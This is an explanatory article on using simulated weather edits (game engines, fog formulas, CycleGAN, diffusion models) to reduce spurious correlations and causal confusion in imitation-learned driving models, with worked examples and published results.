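# Simulated weather changes in driving data as a remedy for spurious correlations, and their limits

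## How driving models come to rely on the wrong cues

Simulated weather augmentation is a technique for training self-driving cars. Engineers use software to make a recorded traffic scene look as though it took place in rain, fog, snow or different light, then train the car's neural network on both the original and altered images. One aim is to give the network more practice with conditions that are scarce in recordings, such as heavy snow. The other, more contested aim is to stop the network from basing its actions on the weather when the weather only happened to coincide with the right action. Whether altered images can do this depends on how the network learns to drive.

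### Learning from recorded drivers

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor input into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed. Traditional self-driving software divides this job among separately designed modules that detect objects, predict their motion, choose a path and control the car. In an end-to-end driving model, engineers train all the steps together to improve the final driving decision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that many influential end-to-end systems still keep an internal map of the road or a list of nearby vehicles, but learn these as part of the driving task. End-to-end models range from ALVINN, a 1980s network that mapped road images to steering commands, to UniAD and VAD (both 2023), which plan a path from several cameras at once.

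Most of these models are trained by imitation learning, which means they learn to reproduce the actions that a human or expert driver took in recorded situations. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, each recorded moment pairs the sensor readings with the driver's action. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the driver's actions across all the pairs. The method is easy to scale because recordings of human driving are plentiful, but the pairs don't show why the driver acted. If a pedestrian steps out on a wet road and the driver brakes, the recording fits "brake for pedestrians" and "brake on wet roads" equally well, and the network will use whichever pattern helps it match the rest of the data.

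Researchers test driving models in two ways. In open-loop testing, they replay a recorded drive, ask the model for a plan at each moment, and measure how far the plan lies from the path the human took, without ever using the plan to move the car. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator for safety, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. The default closed-loop test, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes that each centre on one difficult situation. Open-loop testing is fast and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

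Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between open-loop distance error and closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest error (0.73) but the second-worst driving score (37.72), while Hydra-NeXt had a larger error (0.92) and the best score (65.89). The problem seems to be the distance measure more than open-loop testing itself. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a plan on recorded scenes for collisions, staying on the road and progress, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a correlation of 0.90. Both correlations come from small samples.

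### A cue that works only in the recordings

A spurious correlation links a cue to the right action in the training data, although the cue is not a reason for the action. Suppose a company records driving in two campaigns, one in a city during a rainy autumn and one in the suburbs during a dry summer. City traffic makes drivers brake more often. In the pooled recordings, braking is therefore more common on wet roads, even if no driver ever braked because of the rain. The campaign is a confounder, a factor that influences both what the model sees and what the driver does, and so links the two without one causing the other.

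An imitating model can then develop causal confusion, meaning that it bases its actions on something correlated with the expert's action instead of on what caused that action. Some papers, including *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), also call this shortcut learning. The name "causal confusion" and the standard account of it come from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), whose final version mostly uses the term "causal misidentification".

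"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" opens with a hypothetical example in which two networks of identical design learn from the same recorded drives. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, while Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models match the recordings well, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so when A is driving and nobody else presses the pedal, the light stays off and A fails to stop for a pedestrian.

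Extra information can make a driving model worse. Each additional input may be spuriously correlated with the expert's actions, and training favours the inputs that predict those actions best. In ordinary machine learning, relying on such correlations often does no harm, because the test data come from the same source as the training data and the correlations still hold. In driving, the expert's actions determined what the camera saw next during recording, but the model's own actions determine it on the road. This change in the inputs, called distribution shift, breaks the correlations that depended on the expert being at the wheel.

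The model receives an observation X at time t and tries to predict the expert's action A. Some components of X cause the action, and De Haan and colleagues call the rest nuisance variables. The previous observation and the previous action together form the confounder, because they affect every component of the current observation and are also correlated with the current action. For example, a driver who braked a moment ago turned on the dashboard brake light and is probably still braking.

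To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition they gave the network the expert's previous action as an extra input, either as an additional number or as a symbol printed on the game screen. In the other they left the screen unchanged or replaced the number with random noise. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations. All the networks reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. Networks without the extra input approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but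 still played worse.

Their driving evidence comes from earlier work by Dequan Wang and others, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's own past path. The model with the history predicted held-out data better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), so it would have won an open-loop test. But when it drove, it went about half as far, 144.92 against 268.95, and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, although the spread in the 6.49 figure was almost as large as the figure itself.

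### Finding the true causes by intervention

The proposed remedy is based on interventions. An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable X to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. If someone switched the dashboard light on and off by hand, the expert's braking would not change, which would show that the light does not cause the braking.

Passive recordings don't separate true causes from nuisance variables as clearly. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, while the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Ranking the inputs by this measure would put the nuisance variable ahead of one of the true causes.

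The method of de Haan and colleagues has a training stage and a search stage. In training, a string of n ones and zeros represents a guess about which of the n inputs are causes, so there are 2ⁿ possible guesses. For each example, the procedure draws a guess at random, blanks out the inputs marked zero, and gives the network the guess along with the remaining inputs. This produces a single network that can act under any guess.

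The search then tests the guesses. In "policy execution" mode, the network acts for a whole episode under one guess, and a linear regression on the total rewards estimates which inputs help. Guesses that look more promising get more trials. In "expert query" mode, the procedure picks situations where the guesses lead to the most different actions, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the guess whose actions best match the expert's answers.

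On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct inputs, and policy execution needed only tens of episodes. DAgger, the usual remedy for distribution shift, has the expert label situations the imitator gets into. It needed hundreds of expert queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The Atari games were harder, because a single pixel is neither a cause nor a nuisance. The researchers first compressed each screen into a few dozen numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image from a short code. In a preprint of May 2019, de Haan and colleagues reported these scores for policy execution:

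| Input and training | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Screen showing previous action | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Original screen, compressed | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Screen showing previous action, compressed | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Previous action, compressed, with intervention search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Previous action, compressed, random blanking but no search | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

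The search recovered nearly all of the lost performance in Pong and about half in Enduro. In UpNDown, it did better than the compressed original. Expert queries did not work at all on the Atari games. According to the researchers, this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 under policy execution and from −140 to −165 under expert queries. A street scene does not come divided into separate factors, and policy execution on a real road would mean testing wrong guesses by letting a car drive on them. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated the solution only in simplified, synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the researchers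 had inserted the false cue themselves.

Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It also cites earlier work that blames distribution shift driven by feedback and denies that causal confusion is involved. The two explanations overlap, because in de Haan and colleagues' account a false cue harms performance only once the distribution shifts.

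### Adjusting for the context

Researchers who cannot experiment on the road can sometimes calculate from recordings what an experiment would have found. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) want to correct the model's internal features. In *CausalVAD*, they start from a graph with three variables. The scene S has an arrow to the action Y, which represents the effect the model should learn. The context Z has arrows to both S and Y. Scene and action are therefore connected both directly and through the path S ← Z → Y. Ordinary training picks up both connections and cannot separate them.

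Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, called such a detour a back-door path, because it enters S through an arrow that points into it. He proved that a suitable set of measured variables Z closes the detour. Z must not contain any effects of S, and it must block every back-door path between S and Y. The causal effect is then

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

The left side is the probability that the expert takes action Y if someone sets the scene to S by hand. On the right, P(Y | S, z) is how often the expert took that action in scene S, counting only recordings from context z. P(z) is the share of all recordings that come from context z, whatever the scene looked like. The two are multiplied for each context, and Σ_z means that the results are added up. This calculation, called backdoor adjustment, is what statisticians mean by "controlling for" a variable.

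Suppose the two recording campaigns are equally large. Experts brake in 40% of city frames and 10% of suburban frames, whether the road is wet or dry. The city campaign supplies 80% of the wet frames and 20% of the dry ones. A model that uses only the road surface will learn a braking rate of 34% for wet frames (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 16% for dry ones, so rain seems to double the need to brake. Backdoor adjustment weights each campaign by its overall share, one half, which gives 25% for both wet and dry roads and removes the apparent effect of rain.

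The example is easy because it has one confounder with two known values. Tang and colleagues describe the context in real driving data as hidden and high-dimensional, so nobody has a list of its values or a label for each frame. Statistics alone cannot supply the list because, as Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics*, no statistical method can detect or correct confounding without some prior judgment about what causes what. The formula also needs examples of each scene in each context. If it never rained during the suburban campaign, there is no data to estimate P(Y | S, z) for a wet suburb.

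### Changing the picture instead

Simulator-based augmentation creates the missing combinations. It uses a game engine, a physical formula for fog or rain, or a generative model to turn a frame into one that shows the same street, cars and pedestrians in different weather. The new frame keeps the original label, which is the action or path the expert chose. This is an intervention on the input image, or a pixel-level intervention, because engineers choose the weather instead of leaving it to the recording schedule. If every frame in the example had both a wet and a dry version, experts would brake in 25% of the wet frames and 25% of the dry ones, and wetness would no longer predict braking.

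Researchers disagree about how much simulated weather changes help outside a worked example. The simplest view is that changing the image is enough, because if the weather varies widely while the label stays fixed, the weather no longer helps the model predict the label. That assumes the label should stay fixed, which is doubtful in thick fog, where a sensible driver would have slowed down. Others think the approach is right but the simulated weather needs to be more realistic. A model trained on artificial rain may cope with artificial rain and little else, a loss of performance known as the sim-to-real gap.

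Tang and colleagues object that the simulator's realism and diversity will always limit what pixel changes can do. Rain is only one feature of recordings made in a city in autumn, which also contain low sun, bare trees and a certain mix of traffic. The researchers prefer a feature-level intervention, which removes the influence of context from the model's internal representation. They argue that this covers more of the confounder space, meaning all the factors and combinations of factors that could create spurious correlations. Image changes also have another possible limit, because the most damaging false cues may come from the car's own speed and recent motion, which simulated weather does not alter.

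## The case for changing the picture

In the example of the two recording campaigns, the model's only input was the road surface. A real driving model also receives information about the traffic, but it can still learn to use the weather, because networks recognise a wet road more reliably than they interpret traffic. If the weather predicts the expert's braking better than the model's estimate of the traffic does, training will favour the weather.

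### Rain, braking and a doubtful view of the car ahead

Suppose rain and clear frames are equally common in the recorded data, and an expert brakes exactly when a close car is ahead. A close car is ahead in 80% of the rain frames and 20% of the clear ones, perhaps because it mostly rained during rush hour, so the expert brakes in half of all frames. The model's only direct evidence of the car is a camera cue that indicates either "car" or "no car" and is right 75% of the time in both kinds of weather.

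Bayes' rule gives the probability that the expert is braking. It starts from the odds of braking in the given weather, which in rain are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A "car" cue is three times as likely with a car ahead as without one (75% versus 25%), so it multiplies the odds by 3. A "no car" cue divides them by 3.

| Weather | Cue | Odds of braking, original frames | Probability | Odds with edited copies added | Probability |
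|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Car | 4 × 3 = 12 | 92% | 1 × 3 = 3 | 75% |
| Rain | No car | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 | 57% | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 25% |
| Clear | Car | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% | 1 × 3 = 3 | 75% |
| Clear | No car | 0.25 ÷ 3 = 0.08 | 8% | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 25% |

The best predictor brakes whenever the probability is above 50%. On the original frames, it brakes in both rain rows and in neither clear row, so it uses only the weather, not the cue, and is right 80% of the time. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because this is already the best possible use of the two inputs. If the correlation reverses, so that close cars appear in 20% of rain frames and 80% of clear ones, the same predictor is right only 20% of the time.

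Now engineers copy every frame, change the weather in the copy and keep the label. Half of the rain frames are then originals, with braking in 80% of them, and half are edited clear frames, with braking in 20%. Braking therefore occurs in 50% of all rain frames and, by the same calculation, in 50% of all clear frames. The odds of braking are 1 in either weather before the cue is considered, so only the cue can change them. The best predictor now follows the cue and is right 75% of the time, whether the correlation between weather and braking holds, disappears or reverses.

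Training with simulated weather changes lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on the original data, where the weather did carry information. A team that compared the two models by their accuracy on held-out recordings would therefore wrongly choose the one that relies on the weather.

Editing fewer frames is enough to change the decision. If engineers copied only a random tenth of the frames, the braking rate in rain would fall to 74.5%, just below the 75% at which a "no car" cue outweighs the rain. But the estimated probability of braking would still be higher in rain, so a model that outputs a graded speed could still output a different speed in rain.

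Some of the original frames show rain without a close car, and some show clear weather with one. Counting each of these rare frames four times would balance the data just as well as editing does. Editing is worth the effort when such frames are missing or too few to learn from.

### When an edit counts as an intervention

The edit in the example changed the weather and nothing else. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, worked out what this requires. In their account, a hidden confounder c influences both the label y and the domain d, the conditions in which the picture was taken. The domain produces some features of the image, h_d, such as colour, and the label produces others, h_y, such as shape. A process f_X combines both sets of features into the image x = f_X(h_d, h_y).

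A real intervention happens before the picture exists. If a dataset shows cows on pasture and camels in the desert, somebody would have to take a cow to the desert and photograph it there. An edit comes afterwards, and it can replace the intervention if

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. It requires the edit to commute with the process that makes images, so that taking a picture and then editing it with the function aug gives the same result as changing the conditions and then taking the picture.

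An edit breaks the condition if no change in the weather could have produced the edited picture. For example, a uniform grey veil dims near and distant cars equally, while real fog hides distant cars more. An edit also breaks the condition if it alters h_y. If painted fog covers the car ahead, the frame is still labelled "brake" but no longer shows the reason for braking.

A linear version shows where the second failure enters. Let x = Ch_d + Dh_y + e, where C and D are matrices and e is noise, and let the edit multiply the image by a matrix A. The edited image is

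Ax = ACh_d + ADh_y + Ae

If AD = D and Ae = e, the edit does not change the label's contribution or the noise, and it produces the same image as replacing h_d with C⁻¹ACh_d. If AD differs from D, the edit also changes the part of the image that the model should use.

Ilse and colleagues recommend changing images at random rather than setting them all to one fixed condition. Making every frame sunny requires first identifying the weather in each one, and any error leaves some of the old correlation in place. Random changes don't require this step. The researchers cite earlier work on tissue images from nine laboratories, in which random colour changes worked better than trying to standardise the colour.

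Ilse and colleagues' closest test to the braking example uses coloured digits, a task from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The model has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The digits are also coloured red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Plain training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. When Ilse and colleagues randomly changed the hue and position of the digits, accuracy was 72.1% on the training data and 74.1% on the test data, close to the ceiling of 75%. The drop of about 15 points on the training data was larger than in the braking example because the colour was a better predictor than the rain.

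Accuracy also rose on other tasks. Random rotation raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9% on digits that the researchers had rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, with one angle held back for testing. Random colour changes raised the average from 67.1% to 74.9% on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Most of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

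An imperfect edit can still be worth making. In a simulation with five false features and five useful ones, a model trained with noise added to all five false features performed as well as one that never saw them. Adding noise to only three still beat training without noise, even when the noise also damaged some useful features.

Ilse and colleagues chose their edits with an automatic test. They trained a second network to predict the domain from edited images and kept the edit that lowered its accuracy the most. On rotated digits, rotation was the clear choice, since it cut accuracy to 64.7% and no other edit brought it below 88%. With all ten candidates, however, accuracy was between 96% and 97% on PACS and about 50%, which is chance, on coloured digits. The test did pick useful edits in both cases, but the margins were too small to inspire much confidence in it as a general tool.

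Applying all ten edits at once reduced accuracy to 70.5% on rotated digits, 65.4% on coloured digits and 58.8% on PACS. The results on rotated digits and PACS were worse than with plain training. Random rotation was one cause on PACS, where animals and people usually stand upright. Rotating a picture of a dog preserves its label but removes a feature that helps the model recognise dogs.

### Three ways to break the link

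For digits, Ilse and colleagues assume that the label produces features in the image, but in driving the cause runs the other way, since the car ahead makes the expert brake. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a causal graph that is closer to driving. One factor, Z₀, causes the label. Other factors, Z₁ to Z_n, also appear in the image, and hidden confounders make them correlate with Z₀. In the braking example, Z₀ is the close car and Z₁ is the weather.

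Confounding between two factors can be measured by how much observing one factor differs from setting it. The measure takes the average of log[p(Z_i | Z_j) / p(Z_i | do(Z_j))] and adds the same average with the factors swapped. If neither factor affects the other, setting Z_j doesn't change the distribution of Z_i, so p(Z_i | do(Z_j)) equals p(Z_i). The sum is then 2 × I(Z_i; Z_j), twice the mutual information, which is how much knowing one factor reveals about the other. In the braking example, the close car and the rain have a mutual information of 0.28 bits, so the confounding is 0.56 bits, which the edited copies reduce to zero.

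Reddy and colleagues prove that intervening on Z₀, on the confounded factor, or on both brings the measure to zero. For a driving dataset, engineers could repaint the weather and keep the label, add or remove cars and change the label to match, or do both. The popular method CutMix, which cuts and pastes patches of images, does not have this effect because each patch keeps the old combination of shape and colour. The patchwork also makes the true cause harder to learn.

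To compare the options, they trained classifiers on three sets of digits whose colours or textures matched the label about 95% of the time. They also used a set of celebrity photos in which hair colour, the label, was correlated with gender. The test images had no such correlations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the methods:

| Method | What it changes | Coloured digits | Digits with coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Faces |
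|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nothing | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Repeating the unconfounded images | Nothing | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| CutMix | Pixels | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| CycleGAN | Confounded factors | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| Counterfactual generative network | Both | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 72.9 |
| Conditional GAN | Z₀ | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Conditional diffusion model | Z₀ | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

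These results raise doubts about weather editing. CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one type to another, makes the same kind of change as a weather editor, and it did worse than plain training on all four datasets. Changing Z₀ instead is not always better, because the conditional GAN also changed Z₀ and still did worse than plain training every time. The interventions are equally good in theory, so the large differences between generators suggest that image quality decided the outcome.

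Reddy and colleagues trained the conditional generators on the small unconfounded part of the training data, but repeating those images without editing them beat every method in the table except the diffusion model. A fair test of weather editing should include this simpler alternative whenever the recordings contain enough of the rare combinations.

### Steering a generative model

A generative model trained on biased images tends to reproduce the bias. If most training images of ladles include a hand, most generated ones will too, and adding them to the training data won't remove the correlation. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) address this by steering the generator instead of only sampling from it.

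Mao and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates an image of a requested category from random noise. Moving its hidden features in certain directions changes the viewpoint or background, and each direction has much the same effect in every category. For a chosen category, they moved the features a random distance along one of the 60 strongest directions and generated the image. Because they sampled these movements the same way for all categories, the added variation was independent of the label. They also transferred the look of these images to real photos, which is closer to what a weather editor does.

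No generator controls every background feature, so Mao and colleagues derived a bound for incomplete interventions. If z is the set of changes they made, then

P(y, x | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z)

The middle term is the true effect of the image on the label, and the width of the interval is 1 − P(x | z). The interval is narrower when the edited data make real images x more probable, so edits should produce pictures that resemble real ones. The bound is a weak guarantee because any particular photograph is extremely improbable, which leaves the interval nearly as wide as the range from 0 to 1. It is more useful for ranking edits, and in the paper's experiments accuracy increased with P(x | z).

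The main test was ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. A large network trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, scored 39.4% with steered images and style transfer. An ordinary network trained with the same extra rotation and colour changes scored 37.4%, so steering contributed about 2 points. Adding unsteered samples from the generator instead lowered the score to 36.4%, which supports the claim that steering matters. Mao and colleagues report a gain of over 9 points because they compare their result with a published score of 30.0% for a network trained without the rotation and colour changes.

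Steering also helped on ImageNet-C, a set of photos with artificial corruptions that were absent from the training data. On a scale where an older network's error is 100, the small network's average error fell from 87.2 to 74.7. Its error on snow fell from 87.5 to 77.4, but its error on fog fell only from 80.0 to 77.5. Two ordinary augmentation methods did much better on fog, with errors of 71.9 and 71.0. Varying viewpoint and background seems to be a poor substitute for varying the weather itself.

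Newer generators accept written instructions, so an engineer can ask for rain without finding a direction for it in a hidden layer. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) used such a generator to raise average accuracy on four tests of unfamiliar image styles from 54.8% to about 61%, compared with 55.9% for the best older method. In many of the tests, generating a new picture from text alone worked better than editing an existing one. That works when the label is "elephant", because the new picture still shows an elephant, but a new picture of a street puts the cars in different places, and the recorded path no longer fits. Driving images therefore have to be edited in a way that keeps the geometry of the scene. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) does this for sidewalk driving by estimating the depth of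 each scene and relighting the foreground and background by different amounts.

### What the argument requires

The argument for changing the picture needs five conditions.

The case for changing the picture assumes that engineers have identified the confounder. An edit removes only the correlations involving the features it changes, and a second confounder, such as the time of day, can preserve the spurious link. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, prove a version of this for a linear model with unlimited data. Edits that leave the right answer unchanged never make the estimated causal effect worse, but they improve it only if they vary the spurious features. An engineer who doesn't know which features are spurious could try every harmless edit, as Akbar and colleagues suggest. However, edits that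 look harmless may not be, as suggested by the losses that Ilse and colleagues saw with all ten edits.

*The edit is independent of the label.* Suppose a team considers braking the most important behaviour and adds rainy copies only of the clear frames in which the expert brakes. In the worked example, this would raise the braking rate in rain from 80% to 83% and strengthen the false cue. A generator can introduce the same problem by accident. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that when editing models estimate the context from the input and use that estimate to generate the new version, training on their output does not necessarily stop a model from relying on the context.

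The edit must keep the causes of the driving action visible, such as brake lights, lane markings and pedestrians. This is harder with weather than with backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) can separate the object from its background with a mask, but rain and fog cover the car ahead as well as the road. The edit must also preserve useful context. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) pasted photographed animals onto new backgrounds, and a combined measure of accuracy at unfamiliar cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7. It reached 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserved the habitat.

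Copying an image's label to its edited version assumes that the edit doesn't change the right action. Akbar and colleagues write this assumption as f(gx) = f(x), where f gives the correct answer for an image x and g is the edit. It is doubtful when the edit adds thick fog.

The remedy assumes that the model cannot tell edited images from real ones. If editing leaves a detectable trace, the model can learn one rule for edited frames and another for untouched ones. Images from the road never contain that trace, so the model may still brake for rain when driving.

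## The case for more realistic simulated weather

Researchers who build weather generators tend to see the traces that editing leaves as an engineering problem. They think simulated weather has failed mainly because it was crude, and that each new kind of generator removes some of the flaws that reveal an edit.

A generator has to change everything the weather would change, such as shadows, reflections and spray, and leave everything else as it was. These goals conflict, because a generator that preserves most of a sunny frame also tends to preserve the sunshine. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RealWeather* that earlier methods all fell too far short of one goal or the other.

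### Weather in a game engine

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from 2017, runs on a commercial game engine. In version 0.9, engineers set cloud, rain, puddles, wind and fog density on scales from 0 to 100, and place the sun with two angles. The simulator also produces exact labels automatically, including the outline of every car and the distance to the object at each pixel, because the software placed all the objects.

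Engineers set the weather before the simulation engine renders the image, so changing it is a real intervention by the standard of Ilse and colleagues. The same cars can pass through the same junction in drizzle and in dense fog.

The drawback of CARLA is that artists built its streets, vehicles and trees by hand, so rendering a dozen towns in a thousand weather settings adds no new places. Version 0.9 has no setting for snow, and turning up the rain makes the road look wet without making it slippery. A network trained in CARLA may also learn to rely on clean edges and repeated textures that real cameras don't record.

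Domain randomization is meant to close this gap without realism. Engineers vary the colours, textures, lighting and camera positions in simulated images so widely that real photographs should fall within the range. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres.

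Domain randomization can teach a network to ignore a feature, but training for driving also needs realistic rain. Randomizing the colour of every surface would change brake lights and traffic lights, whose colour is a reason for braking. Random textures also don't reproduce what rain does to a street, such as stretching a headlight's reflection across wet asphalt, so they give the network little practice in seeing through real weather.

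### Fog from a formula

Engineers can avoid hand-built streets by adding weather to real photographs. Fog is the easiest kind to add, because a short formula describes most of its effect:

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of light from an object that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d to the object or the fog density β increases. As the object's light fades, light scattered by the fog replaces it.

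Suppose β is 0.02 per metre. Then t is exp(−1), or 37%, for a car 50 metres away and exp(−3), or about 5%, for a car 150 metres away. The fog adds the same amount of light to the car as to its surroundings at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them is simply multiplied by t. If they differ by 100 of a camera's 255 brightness levels in clear air, the difference falls to 37 levels at 50 metres and 5 levels at 150. Meteorologists put the limit of visibility at the distance where contrast falls to about 5%, so visibility in this fog is about 150 metres.

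Engineers can choose any values for β and A, but they need to know the distance at every pixel. If a depth estimate places the far car at 120 metres instead of 150, the car keeps 9% of its contrast, almost twice as much as it should. The formula also doesn't change the lighting, so a street photographed in sunshine keeps the hard shadows that real fog would have softened or removed. With A and β constant across the image, the fog is perfectly even and headlights have no glow.

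*AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with these faults by separating surfaces from lighting before adding weather. For every pixel, neural networks estimate how far away the surface is, which way it faces, what colour it is without the effects of lighting, and how rough and metallic it is. Measurements from lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses, convert these distances into metres.

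The method then adds snow to upward-facing surfaces or, for rain, turns patches of road into dark, smooth puddles with ripples. Raindrops fall at physically realistic speeds and disappear behind nearer objects. Next, the method recalculates the lighting so that distant objects fade into fog, street lamps have halos and shadows match the new sky. Finally, a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise in small steps, adds the fine texture of camera footage. Liu and colleagues start this stage from a noisy version of the edited video instead of pure noise, which preserves the layout.

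Earlier methods that reconstructed each scene in 3D needed up to an hour per clip. With this method, editing takes between 2.2 seconds for rain and 170.9 seconds for fog on an older graphics processor, plus 128.1 seconds of labelling shared by all weather types. Because the method uses physics to simulate the weather, it doesn't need a collection of bad-weather videos for training.

Liu and colleagues used AutoWeather4D to convert 120 scenes from Waymo's public driving data to rain, snow, fog and night. In the converted scenes, the boxes a detector drew around vehicles scored 0.915 for overlap with the true boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. This was no real improvement on the 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a diffusion model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. But the 12 human raters preferred AutoWeather4D in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with 66.8% for the next best method.

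Liu and colleagues report that their method still struggles with complicated motion, such as the spray from a vehicle's wheels. They also report that heavy fog requires careful tuning, because the fog should hide the distant background that the method is meant to preserve.

### Translation from unpaired photographs

A network can also learn what weather looks like from examples, without a formula. Nobody can photograph the same moment in both sunshine and rain, but CycleGAN needs only a set of clear photographs and a separate set of rainy ones. It did worse than plain training in all four of Reddy and colleagues' tests.

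The method trains two translation networks together. G turns clear photographs into rainy ones, and F does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish translated photographs from real ones, while G and F learn to produce images that those networks classify as real. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x encourages G and F to preserve the scene, because translating a clear photograph x to rain and back should reproduce it.

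This method can learn effects that nobody has written down, but it also learns differences between the two sets of frames that have nothing to do with weather. In the earlier braking example, a close car was ahead in 80% of the rain frames and 20% of the clear ones. To match the real rain frames, G would have to add a close car to three quarters of the clear frames that lacked one, and those frames would keep the label "don't brake". The round-trip penalty discourages such additions but doesn't rule them out, because G can encode the information F uses in patterns too faint for a person to notice.

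Engineers could prevent this by choosing clear and rainy photographs with similar traffic, but a team with enough such photographs would have less need for a translator.

### The colouring-book approach

Diffusion models offer more control over the scene. Along with a text prompt asking for snow or fog, they can take control maps, which are images computed from the original frame that keep its structure but not its colours. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the process to filling in a colouring book. Their system, developed at the electronics company Xiaomi, uses a depth map, a rough sketch and a detailed line drawing.

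The more detail the input image contains, the less the model can change. A depth map lets it repaint the scene, but a line drawing that includes the bark on the trees leaves little room for snow. To measure this effect, Hu and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words, to check whether each frame showed the requested weather, and an object detector to check whether the traffic was still recognisable.

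| Control maps | Frames with the requested weather | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map only | 100% | 0.525 |
| Sketch only | 100% | 0.533 |
| Line drawing only | 56% | 0.652 |
| All three, over the whole frame | 54% | 0.667 |
| All three, with maps limited to certain regions | 96% | 0.639 |
| Same, with extra training weight on key objects | 95% | 0.659 |

The compromise in the last two rows keeps the line drawing only for vehicles, people, traffic signs and traffic lights, removes the sky from the sketch and uses the full depth map. It recovers most of the lost weather with little loss of detection accuracy. When Hu and colleagues doubled the extra weight on the key objects, the weather score fell to 91% and detection accuracy stayed about the same.

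In another test, they converted scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving videos, and ran a 3D object detector on the results. The detector's accuracy was 0.355 on the original frames, 0.338 on the converted ones, and 0.182 on frames from MagicDrive-V2, an earlier generator. AutoAWG also has the best scores in the paper for general video quality, but these are weak evidence of how good its rain or snow is, because Hu and colleagues converted each video in that comparison to the weather it already had.

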